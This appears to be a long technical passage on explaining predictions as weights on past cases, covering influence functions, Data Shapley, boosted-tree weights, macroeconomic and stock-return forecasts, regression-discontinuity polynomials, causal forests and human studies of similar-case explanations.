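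The gap was largest when past cases were few relative to the number of parameters, and it nearly disappeared under a strong penalty. Leverages explain both results. In least squares, they average close to one when there are almost as many coefficients as cases, and a penalty reduces them. Ordinary influence functions may therefore be inaccurate for macroeconomic models with hundreds of predictors and a short history, unless the penalty is strong.

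Koh and Liang also measure the effect on a different quantity, the loss on a new case, meaning how wrong the prediction is. They estimate how removing a past case would change this loss, so they need to know the new case's outcome. For example, removing the case at x = 10 would change the prediction at x = 8 by the same amount whatever the outcome there. If that outcome is 22, the removal would reduce the error from 3.76 to 0.70, so the case was harmful. If it is 18, the removal would increase the error from 0.24 to 3.30, so the case was helpful.

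Influence is useful for tracing mistakes. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test data. The cause wasn't clear from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 predictors had a larger coefficient than the indicator for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the influence scores of the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

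Like the derivative-based weights for neural networks, influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards. Logistic regression satisfies this, and in handwritten digit recognition, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. For the 100 past cases with the largest estimated influence, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

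Later results for neural networks were less favourable. According to *IMU* (2025), Basu and colleagues found that the accuracy of influence estimates depends heavily on a network's depth, width and regularisation, and that the estimates often fail to predict the effects of retraining. Part of the difficulty is that retraining involves randomness. A network's predictions can change even when the data stay the same, and the effect of removing a single case may be hard to separate from that noise.

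Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find relevant text in the training data of small language models. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. For test sentences that only the full-data model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

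In the largest models tested, the best of three approximations found sentences with the property up to 86% of the time for one construction, but only 30% of the time for another. A simple keyword search found the second construction every time. For facts such as the capital of a country, the best approximation found sentences with the property at most 35% of the time. Many of the other sentences it found were still related to the test sentence. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two names involved, for example Paris without France.

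Such a sentence may have affected the model's answer, so a low percentage doesn't prove the scores are wrong. It does mean that a high score is weak evidence that a sentence states the fact in question.

### Data Shapley

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) ask how much each past case is worth to the model as a whole, for example to pay patients for their data. Their method, Data Shapley, gives each past case a Shapley value, which is the average change in the model's performance when that case is added to a subset of the others. They average first over subsets of the same size and then over sizes. Performance usually means accuracy on a set of test cases. One could calculate the values for a single test case, but they would still measure each past case's effect on the error, not on the prediction.

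Averaging over subsets matters when cases overlap. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners. Owners 1 and 2 have the same data, which is enough to get two thirds of the test cases right. Owner 3 has the data needed for the remaining third. Removing only owner 1 or only owner 2 doesn't change the accuracy, because the other has the same data, so measuring value by removal would give both a value of zero. Data Shapley, which averages over subsets, gives each owner a value of one third.

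Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled some cases in three datasets, then inspected the cases from lowest value to highest. This found the mislabelled cases sooner than ranking cases by the effect of removing each one alone. For two of the three models, the removal ranking did little better than inspecting at random. Computing the values exactly would require training on every possible subset, so they estimated them from random samples of subsets.

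Data Shapley is less reliable for choosing which cases to keep. In the example above, the three owners have equal values, yet using the data from owners 1 and 3 gets every test case right, while using the data from owners 1 and 2 gets only two thirds right. The values would also be equal if each owner had a different third of the necessary data, but then any pair would be equally good. Wang and colleagues prove that, without some assumption about how performance depends on the data, choosing between two sets of cases by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing.

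In their experiments on clean data, the highest-valued cases gave results slightly better or worse than a random selection. When many labels were wrong, the values worked well, because a correctly labelled case is nearly always more useful than a mislabelled one. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, add that the highest-valued cases may be duplicates or all belong to one category. They calculate separate values for each test case and combine them so that help with a test case counts for less when the cases already selected help with it too.

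A case's value also depends on which other cases are in the dataset. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) therefore proposes averaging the value over many datasets drawn from the same population. The average is more stable but less suited to explaining a particular prediction by a particular model.

### Testing the weights of boosted trees

Geertsema and Lu tested their AXIL weights for boosted trees both by changing outcomes and by removing cases. They used 20 regression datasets of 252 to 10,000 cases, fitted 100 trees to 80% of the cases in each, and predicted the outcomes of the rest. They compared the weights with scores from other methods, including BoostIn and TREX, a kernel model that imitates the trees. BoostIn multiplies the residuals of a past case and a new one in each tree where they share a leaf, then adds up the products.

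The first test raised the outcomes of 30 randomly chosen past cases by one standard deviation, one case at a time, with the trees' splits kept fixed. It then compared the changes implied by each method's scores with the true changes in up to 50 predictions for new cases. The correlation averaged 0.28 for BoostIn and 0.67 for TREX. For AXIL it was 1.000 on every dataset, because the weights are exact by construction when the splits are fixed. The test therefore shows that the rival scores can't replace the weights, but not that the weights are a good measure of anything else. BoostIn's low correlation also doesn't mean that it fails at its own task, which concerns the loss.

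AXIL could have done badly on the second test, because retraining lets the trees choose new splits, which the weights don't account for. For each of up to 100 predictions per dataset, Geertsema and Lu ranked the past cases by the absolute size of their scores. They removed the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in turn, retrained the model from scratch each time, and averaged the absolute changes in the prediction. A larger average means that the method found cases whose removal changes the prediction more.

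| Method | Sole best | Best or statistically tied |
|---|---|---|
| AXIL | 5 datasets | 18 datasets |
| BoostIn | 2 | 11 |
| TREX | 0 | 9 |

AXIL had the highest average on 14 of the 20 datasets, but most of its leads were too small to distinguish it from all the other methods. Its largest lead was on the Titanic passenger data, where removing the cases it ranked highest changed predictions by 13.99 on average, compared with 9.75 for TREX and 1.33 for cases removed at random. On every dataset, removing AXIL's highest-ranked cases changed predictions at least about twice as much as random removal did. LeafInfluence, which adapts influence functions to boosted trees, had a lower average than AXIL on all 14 datasets small enough to run it.

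This is evidence that large weights help to find influential cases even when the trees can change, which the first test could not have shown. The comparison with the other methods is less clear, because Geertsema and Lu changed the test from an earlier version that measured the increase in loss. They argue that an explanation of a prediction should be judged by changes in the prediction. That is reasonable, but the new test suits AXIL better than it suits methods designed around the loss.

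The test also doesn't measure the direction of the change. In the five-case example, ranking cases by absolute weight would correctly identify the case at x = 10 as the one whose removal changes the prediction most. But removing it would not lower the prediction, even though its contribution is large and positive.

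## What the weights have shown about real forecasts and estimates

Economists have used the weights to examine forecasts of inflation and recessions, a disputed model of stock returns, and estimates of the effects of policies. In the most extensive example, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues fitted seven models to US data starting in 1961 and studied the weights behind forecasts for the 2008–09 financial crisis and the years after the pandemic. They simulated most of these forecasts in 2024, when they already knew the outcomes, by giving the models only data from before those outcomes.

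Six of the models belong to families that earlier sections cover: a regression on recent values and a few composite factors, ridge regression, kernel ridge regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The seventh, the Hemisphere network, forecasts only inflation. It has separate parts for expected inflation, commodity prices and spare capacity in the economy, and combines them according to the Phillips curve, a standard economic theory. For forecasts of inflation and growth from 2020 onwards, the past cases are the 235 quarters up to the end of 2019, so they never include the pandemic years.

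### Measures that summarise the weights

The economists condense the 235 weights behind a forecast into a few numbers. Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the largest 5% of the weights, here 11 quarters. If all the weights were equal, it would be about 5%. They also report the sum of the weights and the sum of the negative weights. Turnover is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one forecast to the next. In the five-case example, moving from x = 3 to x = 8 changes the least-squares weights by 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0 and 0.60, so the turnover is 1.20.

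The inflation forecasts for the third quarter of 2020 show how much these numbers differ between models. The last column is each model's concentration multiplied by its total absolute weight.

| Model | Concentration | Sum of weights | Sum of negative weights | Absolute weight of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Boosted trees | 49% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neural network | 35% | 3.18 | −0.13 | 1.2 |
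| Kernel ridge | 22% | 0.99 | −2.42 | 1.3 |
| Hemisphere network | 18% | 0.43 | −2.41 | 0.9 |
| Ridge | 16% | 1.00 | −5.27 | 1.8 |
| Factor regression | 16% | 1.00 | −18.78 | 6.2 |

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that a forecast deserves more confidence if it draws on a diversified set of past quarters. That standard favors the factor regression over the random forest, but concentration measures how the total weight is divided among quarters and ignores how large that total is. The factor regression's absolute weights add up to more than 38, and its top 11 quarters have an average absolute weight of about 0.56, compared with 0.05 in the random forest. An error of one percentage point in one of those quarters would therefore change the factor regression's forecast roughly ten times as much.

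Weights with no pattern would also have low concentration. If the weights were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the top 5% would make up about 15% of the absolute total. The two linear models are close to that figure in all three quarters that the economists examine most closely.

The models differ even more in turnover, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights from one forecast to the next. Turnover can be at most 2 when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The factor regression's turnover averaged more than 15 per quarter, so an economist who used its weights to explain the forecasts through historical parallels would have needed a very different explanation each quarter.

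### The inflation forecasts of 2020 to 2022

Inflation was 4.5% in the third quarter of 2020, but every model forecast less, some as low as −5%. All the machine-learning models had put large weights on the financial crisis. The economists single out the fourth quarter of 2008, when oil prices also fell sharply. The neural network gave a weight of more than 0.20 to the first quarter of 2009 and nearly 0.10 to the last quarter of 2001. The Hemisphere network and ridge regression also gave negative weights to the inflation surge of the late 1970s, so high inflation in those years lowered their forecasts.

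This diagnosis is useful because a forecast of −5%, though obviously suspicious, doesn't by itself show whether the model treated the pandemic as another financial crisis, as the reverse of an oil shock, or as both.

By the first quarter of 2021, inflation was 4%, and the models' forecasts differed. The boosted trees, the random forest, the neural network and the factor regression spread their weights fairly evenly and forecast about 3.6%, the average since 1961. Ridge regression gave large weights to the 2010s and forecast close to 2%. Only two models gave large weights to the 1970s. The Hemisphere network gave its largest weight to the second quarter of 1979. Kernel ridge regression gave large weights to both inflation surges of that decade, and its forecast was too high.

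The paper first states that all the models captured the similarity between the inflation peak in the second quarter of 2022 and the 1970s, but its detailed account describes ridge regression as an exception. Ridge regression also missed most of the rise in inflation.

That agreement is less informative than it may seem, because a very high forecast already implies roughly where the weights must be. A random forest averages past outcomes with non-negative weights, so it can forecast very high inflation only by putting weight on quarters when inflation was very high. Almost all such quarters between 1961 and 2019 fall in the 1970s and early 1980s. The weights are more informative for early 2021, when several different sets of precedents could have produced a forecast between 2% and 5%.

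The next table lists these precedents with each model's accuracy. Errors are divided by those of a simple autoregression, which forecasts inflation from its own last four values, so a figure below 1 means the model was more accurate than the autoregression.

| Model | Weight on the 1970s for early 2021 | Relative error, 2020–24 | Relative error, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere network | Second surge | 1.36 | 0.90 |
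| Kernel ridge | Both surges | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Boosted trees | Little | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Random forest | Little | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Neural network | Little | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Ridge | Little | 1.60 | 1.45 |
| Factor regression | Little | 4.30 | 1.82 |

The two models that were early to draw on the 1970s were the most accurate from 2021 onwards. This is some evidence that their precedents were good, but the period has only 13 quarters, and the boosted trees did almost as well without those precedents. If we include 2020, the boosted trees were the most accurate model and the Hemisphere network was less accurate than the autoregression.

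The forecasts for the second quarter of 2021 show why such precedents were hard to use at the time. The Hemisphere network gave large weights to both surges of the 1970s and correctly forecast 5%. The ordinary neural network gave the 1970s almost no weight, drew on the mid-1980s, 2009 and 2015, and was 7.5 percentage points too low. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that an analyst in mid-2021 would have had "quantitative backing" for expecting high inflation to return, but an analyst with both sets of weights would also have had it for expecting inflation to fall. The weights explained why the two models disagreed, but choosing between them required other evidence.

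### Do the precedents depend on what is being forecast?

In ridge regression with a given penalty, the weights depend only on the predictors. If an economist uses the same predictors and penalty to forecast inflation and GDP growth, both forecasts have the same weights on the same quarters. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that the weights are also the same for forecasts one, two and four quarters ahead, apart from a shift in dates. An economist would normally choose different precedents for different questions, since a quarter with a similar oil shock may be a good guide to inflation but a poor one to employment. The nonlinear models can make this distinction because they learn from the outcomes which differences between quarters matter.

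Two models can also make similar forecasts from different precedents. For the rise in unemployment in early 2009, the neural network and the factor regression were the most accurate. Both put large positive weights on earlier recessions, but the factor regression also put large negative weights on the 1960s and early 1970s, when unemployment was low. Its negative weights added up to −8.28, compared with −0.07 for the network. If both forecasts are equally good, accuracy alone can't establish which set of precedents better explains events.

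### Removing implausible precedents

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues suggest that an analyst who had seen the weights behind the forecasts for the third quarter of 2020 could have removed the implausible contributions by hand. They note that this would have brought the forecasts from the Hemisphere network and ridge regression back above zero.

They describe this correction after the outcome was known, when a bad precedent is much easier to recognise. They report no test in which someone chose a rule for removing contributions and then applied it to forecasts whose outcomes were unknown. Their March 2026 slides include the same accuracy figures and no such test.

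In one case from their own results, the correction would probably have done harm. The boosted trees forecast inflation for the second quarter of 2020 very accurately. That forecast relied mainly on the last quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009, during the financial crisis, and on the first quarter of 2015, during Europe's debt crisis. An analyst who had decided in early 2020 that the financial crisis was a poor guide to a pandemic would have removed the contributions that made the forecast accurate. One quarter later, the same reliance on the financial crisis produced a large error.

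High concentration wouldn't have been a reliable warning either. In the boosted trees' forecast of unemployment for early 2009, the top 5% of weights made up more than 60% of the total, mainly because of the first quarter of 1975. The economists say a forecast this concentrated would deserve further scrutiny, but it captured the rise in unemployment fairly well. The forecast made four quarters ahead missed the rise almost completely, though its top 5% of weights made up only 10% of the total.

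As the previous section showed, removing a case's contribution amounts to replacing its outcome with the reference value, and the case still affects all the other weights. An analyst who thinks a quarter doesn't belong in the sample should refit the model without it.

A proper test would be simple. Analysts could look at the weights each quarter, record which contributions they would remove and why, and compare the errors of the original and corrected forecasts a few years later. The same slides leave confidence bands for the weights to future work, so an analyst cannot yet tell how stable the weights are, such as whether a large weight on 1979 would stay large if the data changed slightly.

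### The recession warnings

The same models also signalled recessions that didn't come. With data up to the third quarter of 2022, most of them forecast zero or negative growth over the following two quarters, but the economy kept growing. The random forest and the neural network relied heavily on the financial crisis and on earlier periods of rapid interest-rate rises. Professional forecasters had also expected a slowdown, but their average forecast for early 2023 was growth of 1.1%. Kernel ridge regression later gave high probabilities of recession for two months that were not in one, 89% for August 2023 and more than 90% for May 2024. For these estimates, it mainly used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

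The study's forecasts for 2025 are a better test, because the economists published them in December 2024. The random forest and the neural network forecast a mild fall in GDP for the first quarter, again relying on the financial crisis and the recessions of the 1980s and 1990s. The estimated probability of a recession in May 2025 was almost 75% for the random forest and 33% for the network. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues cautioned that most of these models had raised a false alarm in 2022.

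US GDP fell slightly in the first quarter of 2025, largely because companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs took effect, and grew strongly in the second quarter. The warning of a recession in May therefore seems to have been another false alarm. The GDP forecasts had the right sign even though the precedents behind them, financial distress and high interest rates, had little to do with the actual cause, so a correct forecast is weak evidence that its precedents were apt.

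The charts of the random forest's warnings may also have made them more persuasive. The outcome is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise, so only recession months can contribute. Even a forecast with a 10% probability gets all of its contributions from past recessions, and the 90% of the weight on months of growth doesn't appear in the chart. Plotting the weights alongside the contributions would avoid this.

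In 2026, Goulet Coulombe applied the weights to a forecast of the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates for the end of 2024. The model forecast a change of 0.72, and the actual change was 0.93. The first quarter of 1981 had the second-largest weight, almost all of it from the straight-line part of the model. He describes the interest-rate shocks of that era as the closest historical analogue. But the quarter's weight was only 0.032. The forecast blended many quarters, so naming one overstates how much the forecast depended on it.

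### Stock returns and the virtue of complexity

The weights have been more decisive in a dispute about predicting the stock market. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that models with more parameters than observations predict returns better than simple ones. Its most striking model forecasts next month's return on the US market from only the previous 12 months of data. The model turns 15 standard predictors, such as interest rates and the ratio of dividends to prices, into 12,000 random features. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a random mixture of the predictors.

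*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) reports that an investor who bought more when the forecast return was higher would have earned a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 a year. (The Sharpe ratio is the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by its volatility.) Most of this was beyond what holding the market would explain. Kelly, who also works for the investment firm AQR, recommends using as many features as one can compute.

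No one could interpret 12,000 coefficients, but the same forecast has only 12 weights. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, calculated them. In the version without an explicit penalty, the weights are

w = z₀′Z′(ZZ′)⁻¹

where z₀ holds this month's features and Z holds those of the 12 past months. This is the second ridge formula with the penalty reduced to zero. With so many random features, their inner products come very close to a Gaussian kernel of the original 15 predictors:

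K = exp(−2 × squared distance)

The model is therefore close to kernel ridge regression on 15 predictors with almost no penalty. (The original model also rescales each feature, which Nagel approximates by adding a constant to the kernel values.)

Most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so the past month most like the present is usually the latest one, and recent returns tend to get the largest weights. The weights are smaller when the predictors have been moving more. If there were only one past month, its weight would be exp(−0.08), or 0.92, at a distance of 0.2 from the present, and exp(−2), or 0.14, at a distance of 1. Because the model has no intercept, the weights need not sum to one, and the whole forecast shrinks towards zero in volatile periods.

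Nagel concludes that the model amounts to momentum, the well-known strategy of buying after recent gains, but with smaller bets in volatile times. He wrote a simple rule that does the same thing without fitting. It gives the latest return a weight of 12, the one before it 11, and so on down to 1, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. The rule's return beyond the market's had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the model with 12,000 features. Accounting for the rule removed about two thirds of the model's extra return, and the rest was no longer statistically significant.

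### Did the model learn anything?

The weights alone don't settle this question. They don't depend on past returns, but neither do the weights in ordinary least squares, which can learn from outcomes. If we reversed the order of the five outcomes in the running example, the weights would stay the same and the fitted line would slope downwards. With several decades of data, a kernel method could find past months with similar predictors and average the returns that followed them. Nagel argues that 12 months are too few for this, because the only similar months are the most recent ones.

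To test the argument, he first added a random component to the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A model that learned from the data should have stopped betting on momentum, or at least lost its advantage. Instead, the model kept putting positive weights on recent returns and did worse than the market would explain, though the estimate of this underperformance is not very precise (t-statistic of −1.8).

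In another test, he kept the real returns but scrambled the predictors by randomly reversing the direction of each monthly shock to each one. This destroyed most of their information about future returns but kept them slow-moving and preserved their quiet and volatile periods. The model performed nearly as well with the scrambled predictors. Its information ratio, which measures the extra return relative to its risk, was 0.228, compared with 0.255 with the real ones.

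Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They ran a similar test with artificial predictors and found that the model no longer did well, which suggests that the real predictors matter. Nagel answers that their artificial predictors were equally volatile at all times. This removed the variation that leads the model to make smaller bets at certain times, so both sides' results are consistent with his account. However, his own scrambled predictors kept the timing of volatile periods, and he concedes that a nonlinear model could in principle learn something from that.

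He also limits his conclusion to this use of the method. In a related model that compares many individual stocks, the past cases include other companies as well as earlier months. That model did better with 360 months of data than with 12, which he takes as a sign that it learned real patterns. The stock-market model, by contrast, did best with 12 months, when it had the least data.

In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) add an intercept and centre the features. The weights then sum to one, and a heavy penalty pulls each one towards 1/12, so the forecast approaches the average return over the past year. The table compares Sharpe ratios for investors who followed each forecast.

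| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of the past 12 returns | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 12,000 features, penalty of 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The complex models did little better than the plain average in the earlier period and no better in the later one, when both did worse than the market. When Guo and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the penalty each month, they got the largest available value 48% of the time. They also replaced each window of features with one from a randomly chosen period. The Sharpe ratio from the real features was only at the 33rd percentile of those from the random replacements.

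Guo and colleagues regard the 12-month average as a more direct explanation than Nagel's momentum rule. Their models differ somewhat, since Nagel kept the original version without an intercept, but in both accounts the forecasts mostly summarise recent returns. Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, applied the method to eight exchange rates against the dollar. The method clearly beat ordinary least squares when there were few months of data, but least squares is very erratic with so little data, and the paper is mainly about why complexity fails for exchange rates.

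In their 16-case example, Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington also expressed a model with random features and their own method as weights on the same past cases. This shows how the two differ, but not which one forecasts better. Nagel's comparison was more informative because the pattern in the weights led to predictions he could check about what would happen if the data changed.

### Polynomials at a cut-off

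Weights can also expose problems in estimates of causal effects. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cut-off. For example, if students with test scores below 50 must attend summer school, a researcher can estimate the effect of summer school from the jump in later results at 50. A common method fits one curve to each side and measures the gap between the curves at the cut-off. Each curve's value there is a prediction at the edge of its data, so the estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes on one side minus a weighted sum of those on the other.

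Researchers often used polynomials of the third degree or higher for these curves. In *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), Gelman and Imbens objected to this partly because of the weights. The problem appears even with many students and evenly spread scores. The table gives the weights on one side of the cut-off as multiples of an equal share.

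| Degree of polynomial | At the cut-off | Halfway | At the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | −2 |
| 2 | 9 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | −1.5 | −4 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 5 | 36 | 1.9 | −6 |
| 6 | 49 | −2.2 | 7 |

The students at the far end are the least relevant to the cut-off, yet their weights grow with the polynomial's degree and change sign with each added degree. Moving from a fourth-degree to a fifth-degree polynomial changes a weight from 5 equal shares to −6. If those students had unusually good results, the two polynomials could give quite different estimates, and a researcher has no good reason to prefer either. The variance of the curve's value at the cut-off grows in proportion to the first column, so it is about 12 times as large for the sixth degree as for a straight line.

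Gelman and Imbens recommend fitting straight lines or quadratic curves to the cases near the cut-off instead. A straight line through all the data still gives the far end a weight of −2 shares, and it will be wrong if the true relation curves. Fitting only the nearby cases gives the distant ones no weight. As in other linear regressions, a researcher can check these weights before looking at the outcomes.

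In this use, the researcher already knows that cases near the cut-off should matter most, and checks whether those cases get the most weight. This check doesn't require the weights to measure similarity or influence.

### Treatment weights that don't sum to one

Knaus applied a similar check to machine-learning estimates of treatment effects. In the simplest estimate, the average outcome of treated people minus that of untreated people, the weights sum to 1 in the treated group and −1 in the untreated group. So if the treatment had raised every treated person's outcome by one more unit, the estimate would also be one unit higher. Knaus found that standard versions of several estimators lack this property, including causal forests, which estimate how an effect varies between people.

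A causal forest normally begins with two ordinary forests, one to predict each person's outcome and another to predict their probability of treatment. It then relates the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes to the gaps between actual treatment and its predicted probability. An example with four people shows what can go wrong. The two treated people have outcomes of 10 and 12, and the two untreated people have outcomes of 6 and 8, so the treated average is 4 higher.

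Suppose the outcome model predicts the overall average of 9 for everyone, while the treatment model gives the treated people a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.4. The outcome gaps are 1, 3, −3 and −1, and the treatment gaps are 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. The products of each person's two gaps add up to 3.2, and dividing by the sum of the squared treatment gaps, 0.64, gives an estimated effect of 5. Each treated person's outcome has a weight of 0.625 and each untreated person's has −0.625, so the weights total 1.25 for the treated and −1.25 for the untreated. Raising both treated outcomes by 1 would raise the estimate by 1.25.

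This happens because the treatment model distinguishes between the two groups, while the outcome model predicts the average for everyone. If the treatment model also predicted the average, 0.5, for everyone, the weights would be 0.5 and −0.5 and the estimate would be 4. More generally, the totals are correct if both predictions use the same weights on the same people. Two forests grown separately usually group people differently, so their weights don't match.

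An analyst can check for this by replacing each outcome with 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, and keeping the original weights. The treatment then changes the outcome from 0 to 1, so its effect is exactly 1, but the weights in this example give 1.25. The same error would be hard to notice with real outcomes, because nobody knows the true effect and an estimate of 5 looks as plausible as 4.

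## Can people use the weights as an explanation?

The fourth premise is that a person can understand the weights and use them. Whether this is true depends on how many weights there are, how an analyst presents them, and what the person already knows about the past cases, so algebra can't settle it.

### From 235 quarters to a million customers

A macroeconomic forecast has about 250 weights in date order, and Goulet Coulombe and colleagues plot them in two ways. One chart shows the weights over time, usually as a four-quarter moving average, next to a line that marks an equal share. The other shows a line that starts at the average outcome and adds each quarter's contribution in turn, ending at the forecast. Readers can see where this line jumps and look up what happened in that quarter.

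Both charts can mislead. The moving average turns a single weight of 0.20 into four values of 0.05, so the peak no longer identifies one quarter. It also largely cancels neighbouring weights of opposite sign. In the second chart, the line can be flat even across quarters with high weights. When the models forecast GDP growth for the last quarter of 2009, they put high weights on earlier recoveries, but growth in those periods had been close to its average, so the line barely moved.

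Neither chart would help a bank that predicts losses from a million past customers, who have no natural order. For large cross-sections like this one, the economists think examining the weights one by one yields little for the effort.

The bank may also be unable to show anyone its customers' records. Card and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position could show the weights and outcomes alone. A reader would then learn how unusual the new case is, but not what makes it similar to the past cases in the model.

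Adding up the weights within groups shortens the list and keeps the sum exact. For the least-squares prediction at x = 8 in the five-case example, the four cases on the left have a total weight of 0.32 and contribute 4.64, and the case at x = 10 contributes the other 13.60. The bank could group its customers by region or by year. But someone has to choose the groups, and large weights of opposite sign can cancel to give a small total.

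### Keeping only the largest weights

Another way to shorten the list is to drop the small weights. In *Simplifying Random Forests' Probabilistic Forecasts*, Koster and Krüger (2024) keep only a random forest's largest few weights for each new case and divide them by their total so that they sum to one, without refitting the forest.

They illustrate this with a German survey that asked many of the same people about their pay year after year. The task is to predict the 2019 salary of a 47-year-old man who lives alone, has 14.5 years of education and works full-time in financial services. The forest spreads its weight over 171 earlier responses and predicts €84,705. The five largest weights, which add up to 0.47, belong to these responses, all from men in the same sector who live alone:

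| Survey year | Age | Years of education | Weight after rescaling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45 | 14.5 | 30.6% | €94,903 |
| 2018 | 45 | 18 | 24.6% | €79,206 |
| 2017 | 44 | 15 | 17.3% | €100,433 |
| 2016 | 44 | 14.5 | 16.0% | €51,608 |
| 2015 | 43 | 14.5 | 11.6% | €87,173 |

The shortened list predicts €84,184, and the man earned €83,279. Anyone can read this table in a minute. It also shows that the first, fourth and fifth rows are the man's own answers from earlier years, which a reader might have missed among 171 weights.

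The shortened weights reproduce the shortened prediction exactly, but they no longer describe the forest, because rescaling has more than doubled them. The first response has a weight of 0.306 in the table but only about 0.14 in the forest. With the trees held fixed, raising that response by €10,000 would add €3,060 to the shortened prediction and about €1,440 to the forest's.

The two predictions are close here because the 166 dropped responses have a weighted average income of about €85,200, nearly the same as the average for the five kept ones. If the dropped responses had averaged €60,000, the forest would have predicted about €71,400, but the table of five would not have changed and would still have given €84,184. A reader can't detect such a gap from the table alone, so an analyst should also report the forest's own prediction and the total weight of the dropped responses.

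Koster and Krüger tested how shortening affects accuracy on 18 datasets, each with about 4,500 to 765,000 past cases. They grew forests of 1,000 trees and compared the full and shortened versions on new cases. They also treated the weights as probabilities and scored each version's predicted distribution of outcomes. The table gives medians across the datasets.

| Cases kept | Their share of the forest's weight | Change in squared error | Change in error for the range of outcomes |
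|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | +22% | +25% |
| 5 | 20% | +12% | +14% |
| 10 | 28% | +2% | +5% |
| 20 | 40% | −2% | 0% |
| 50 | 60% | −5% | −2% |

The ten cases with the largest weights predict almost as well as the whole forest, although they typically have little more than a quarter of the total weight. Keeping 20 or 50 cases even improves the predictions slightly. Koster and Krüger explain this with a model in which the forest estimates large weights well and small ones badly, so dropping the small ones removes noise. If the small weights are accurate, dropping them makes the predictions worse.

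The medians hide large differences between datasets. Keeping three cases raised the squared error by 61% on one dataset and lowered it by 31% on another. For delays on Zurich's public transport, the 50 largest weights made up only 23% of the total weight. The predictors in that dataset contain little information about the outcome, so the best prediction is close to an overall average, which no short list of cases can represent well.

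This method depends on forest weights being non-negative. For the least-squares prediction at x = 100, the two largest weights in absolute value are 11.72 and −5.56. Keeping only those two and rescaling them gives a prediction of 29 instead of the line's 115.76. The method could fail in the same way for other linear forecasts with large positive and negative weights, such as those from the factor regression.

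For classifiers, an analyst can check whether a short list of past cases gives the same category as the full model. In Card and colleagues' weighted-averaging networks, the single nearest past case did so for 76% to 98% of new cases, depending on the dataset. With 100 cases, the range was 83% to 100%. But matching a category is much easier than matching a number. One past case always gives a probability of 0 or 1, and Card and colleagues did not expect short lists to give reliable probabilities. A short list may therefore be enough to explain why a network classified a picture as a shirt, but not why it estimated a borrower's risk of default at 12%.

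Forecasters could avoid the mismatch by using the shortened model to make the actual forecast, since the few remaining weights would then explain it exactly. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues similarly suggest that future work penalise the weights directly during fitting so that fewer of them matter.

### Experiments with similar cases

Short lists resemble the explanations that researchers have tested on people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people online to judge whether a neural network had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap, a feature attribution that highlights the parts of the picture that mattered to the network, and others saw the three most similar pictures from the training data. Each person judged 30 pictures with one kind of explanation.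 The network had mislabelled two thirds of the pictures in the pool, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it.

On pictures of everyday things, people were right 76.1% of the time with similar pictures, 72.6% or 73.9% with the two kinds of heatmap, and 72.4% with the confidence score alone. Similar pictures made people less accurate on dog breeds, where those who saw them were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for those who saw only the confidence score.

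The harm probably has a lot to do with Nguyen and colleagues taking all three pictures from the category that the network had predicted. If it mistook a Gordon setter for a mountain dog, people saw three mountain dogs, and few knew dogs well enough to spot the difference. A full set of weights would also include past cases that count against the prediction. The large share of errors mattered too. When the researchers left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often they normally occur, people with similar pictures were right on 82.9% of the dogs, slightly better than the network alone.

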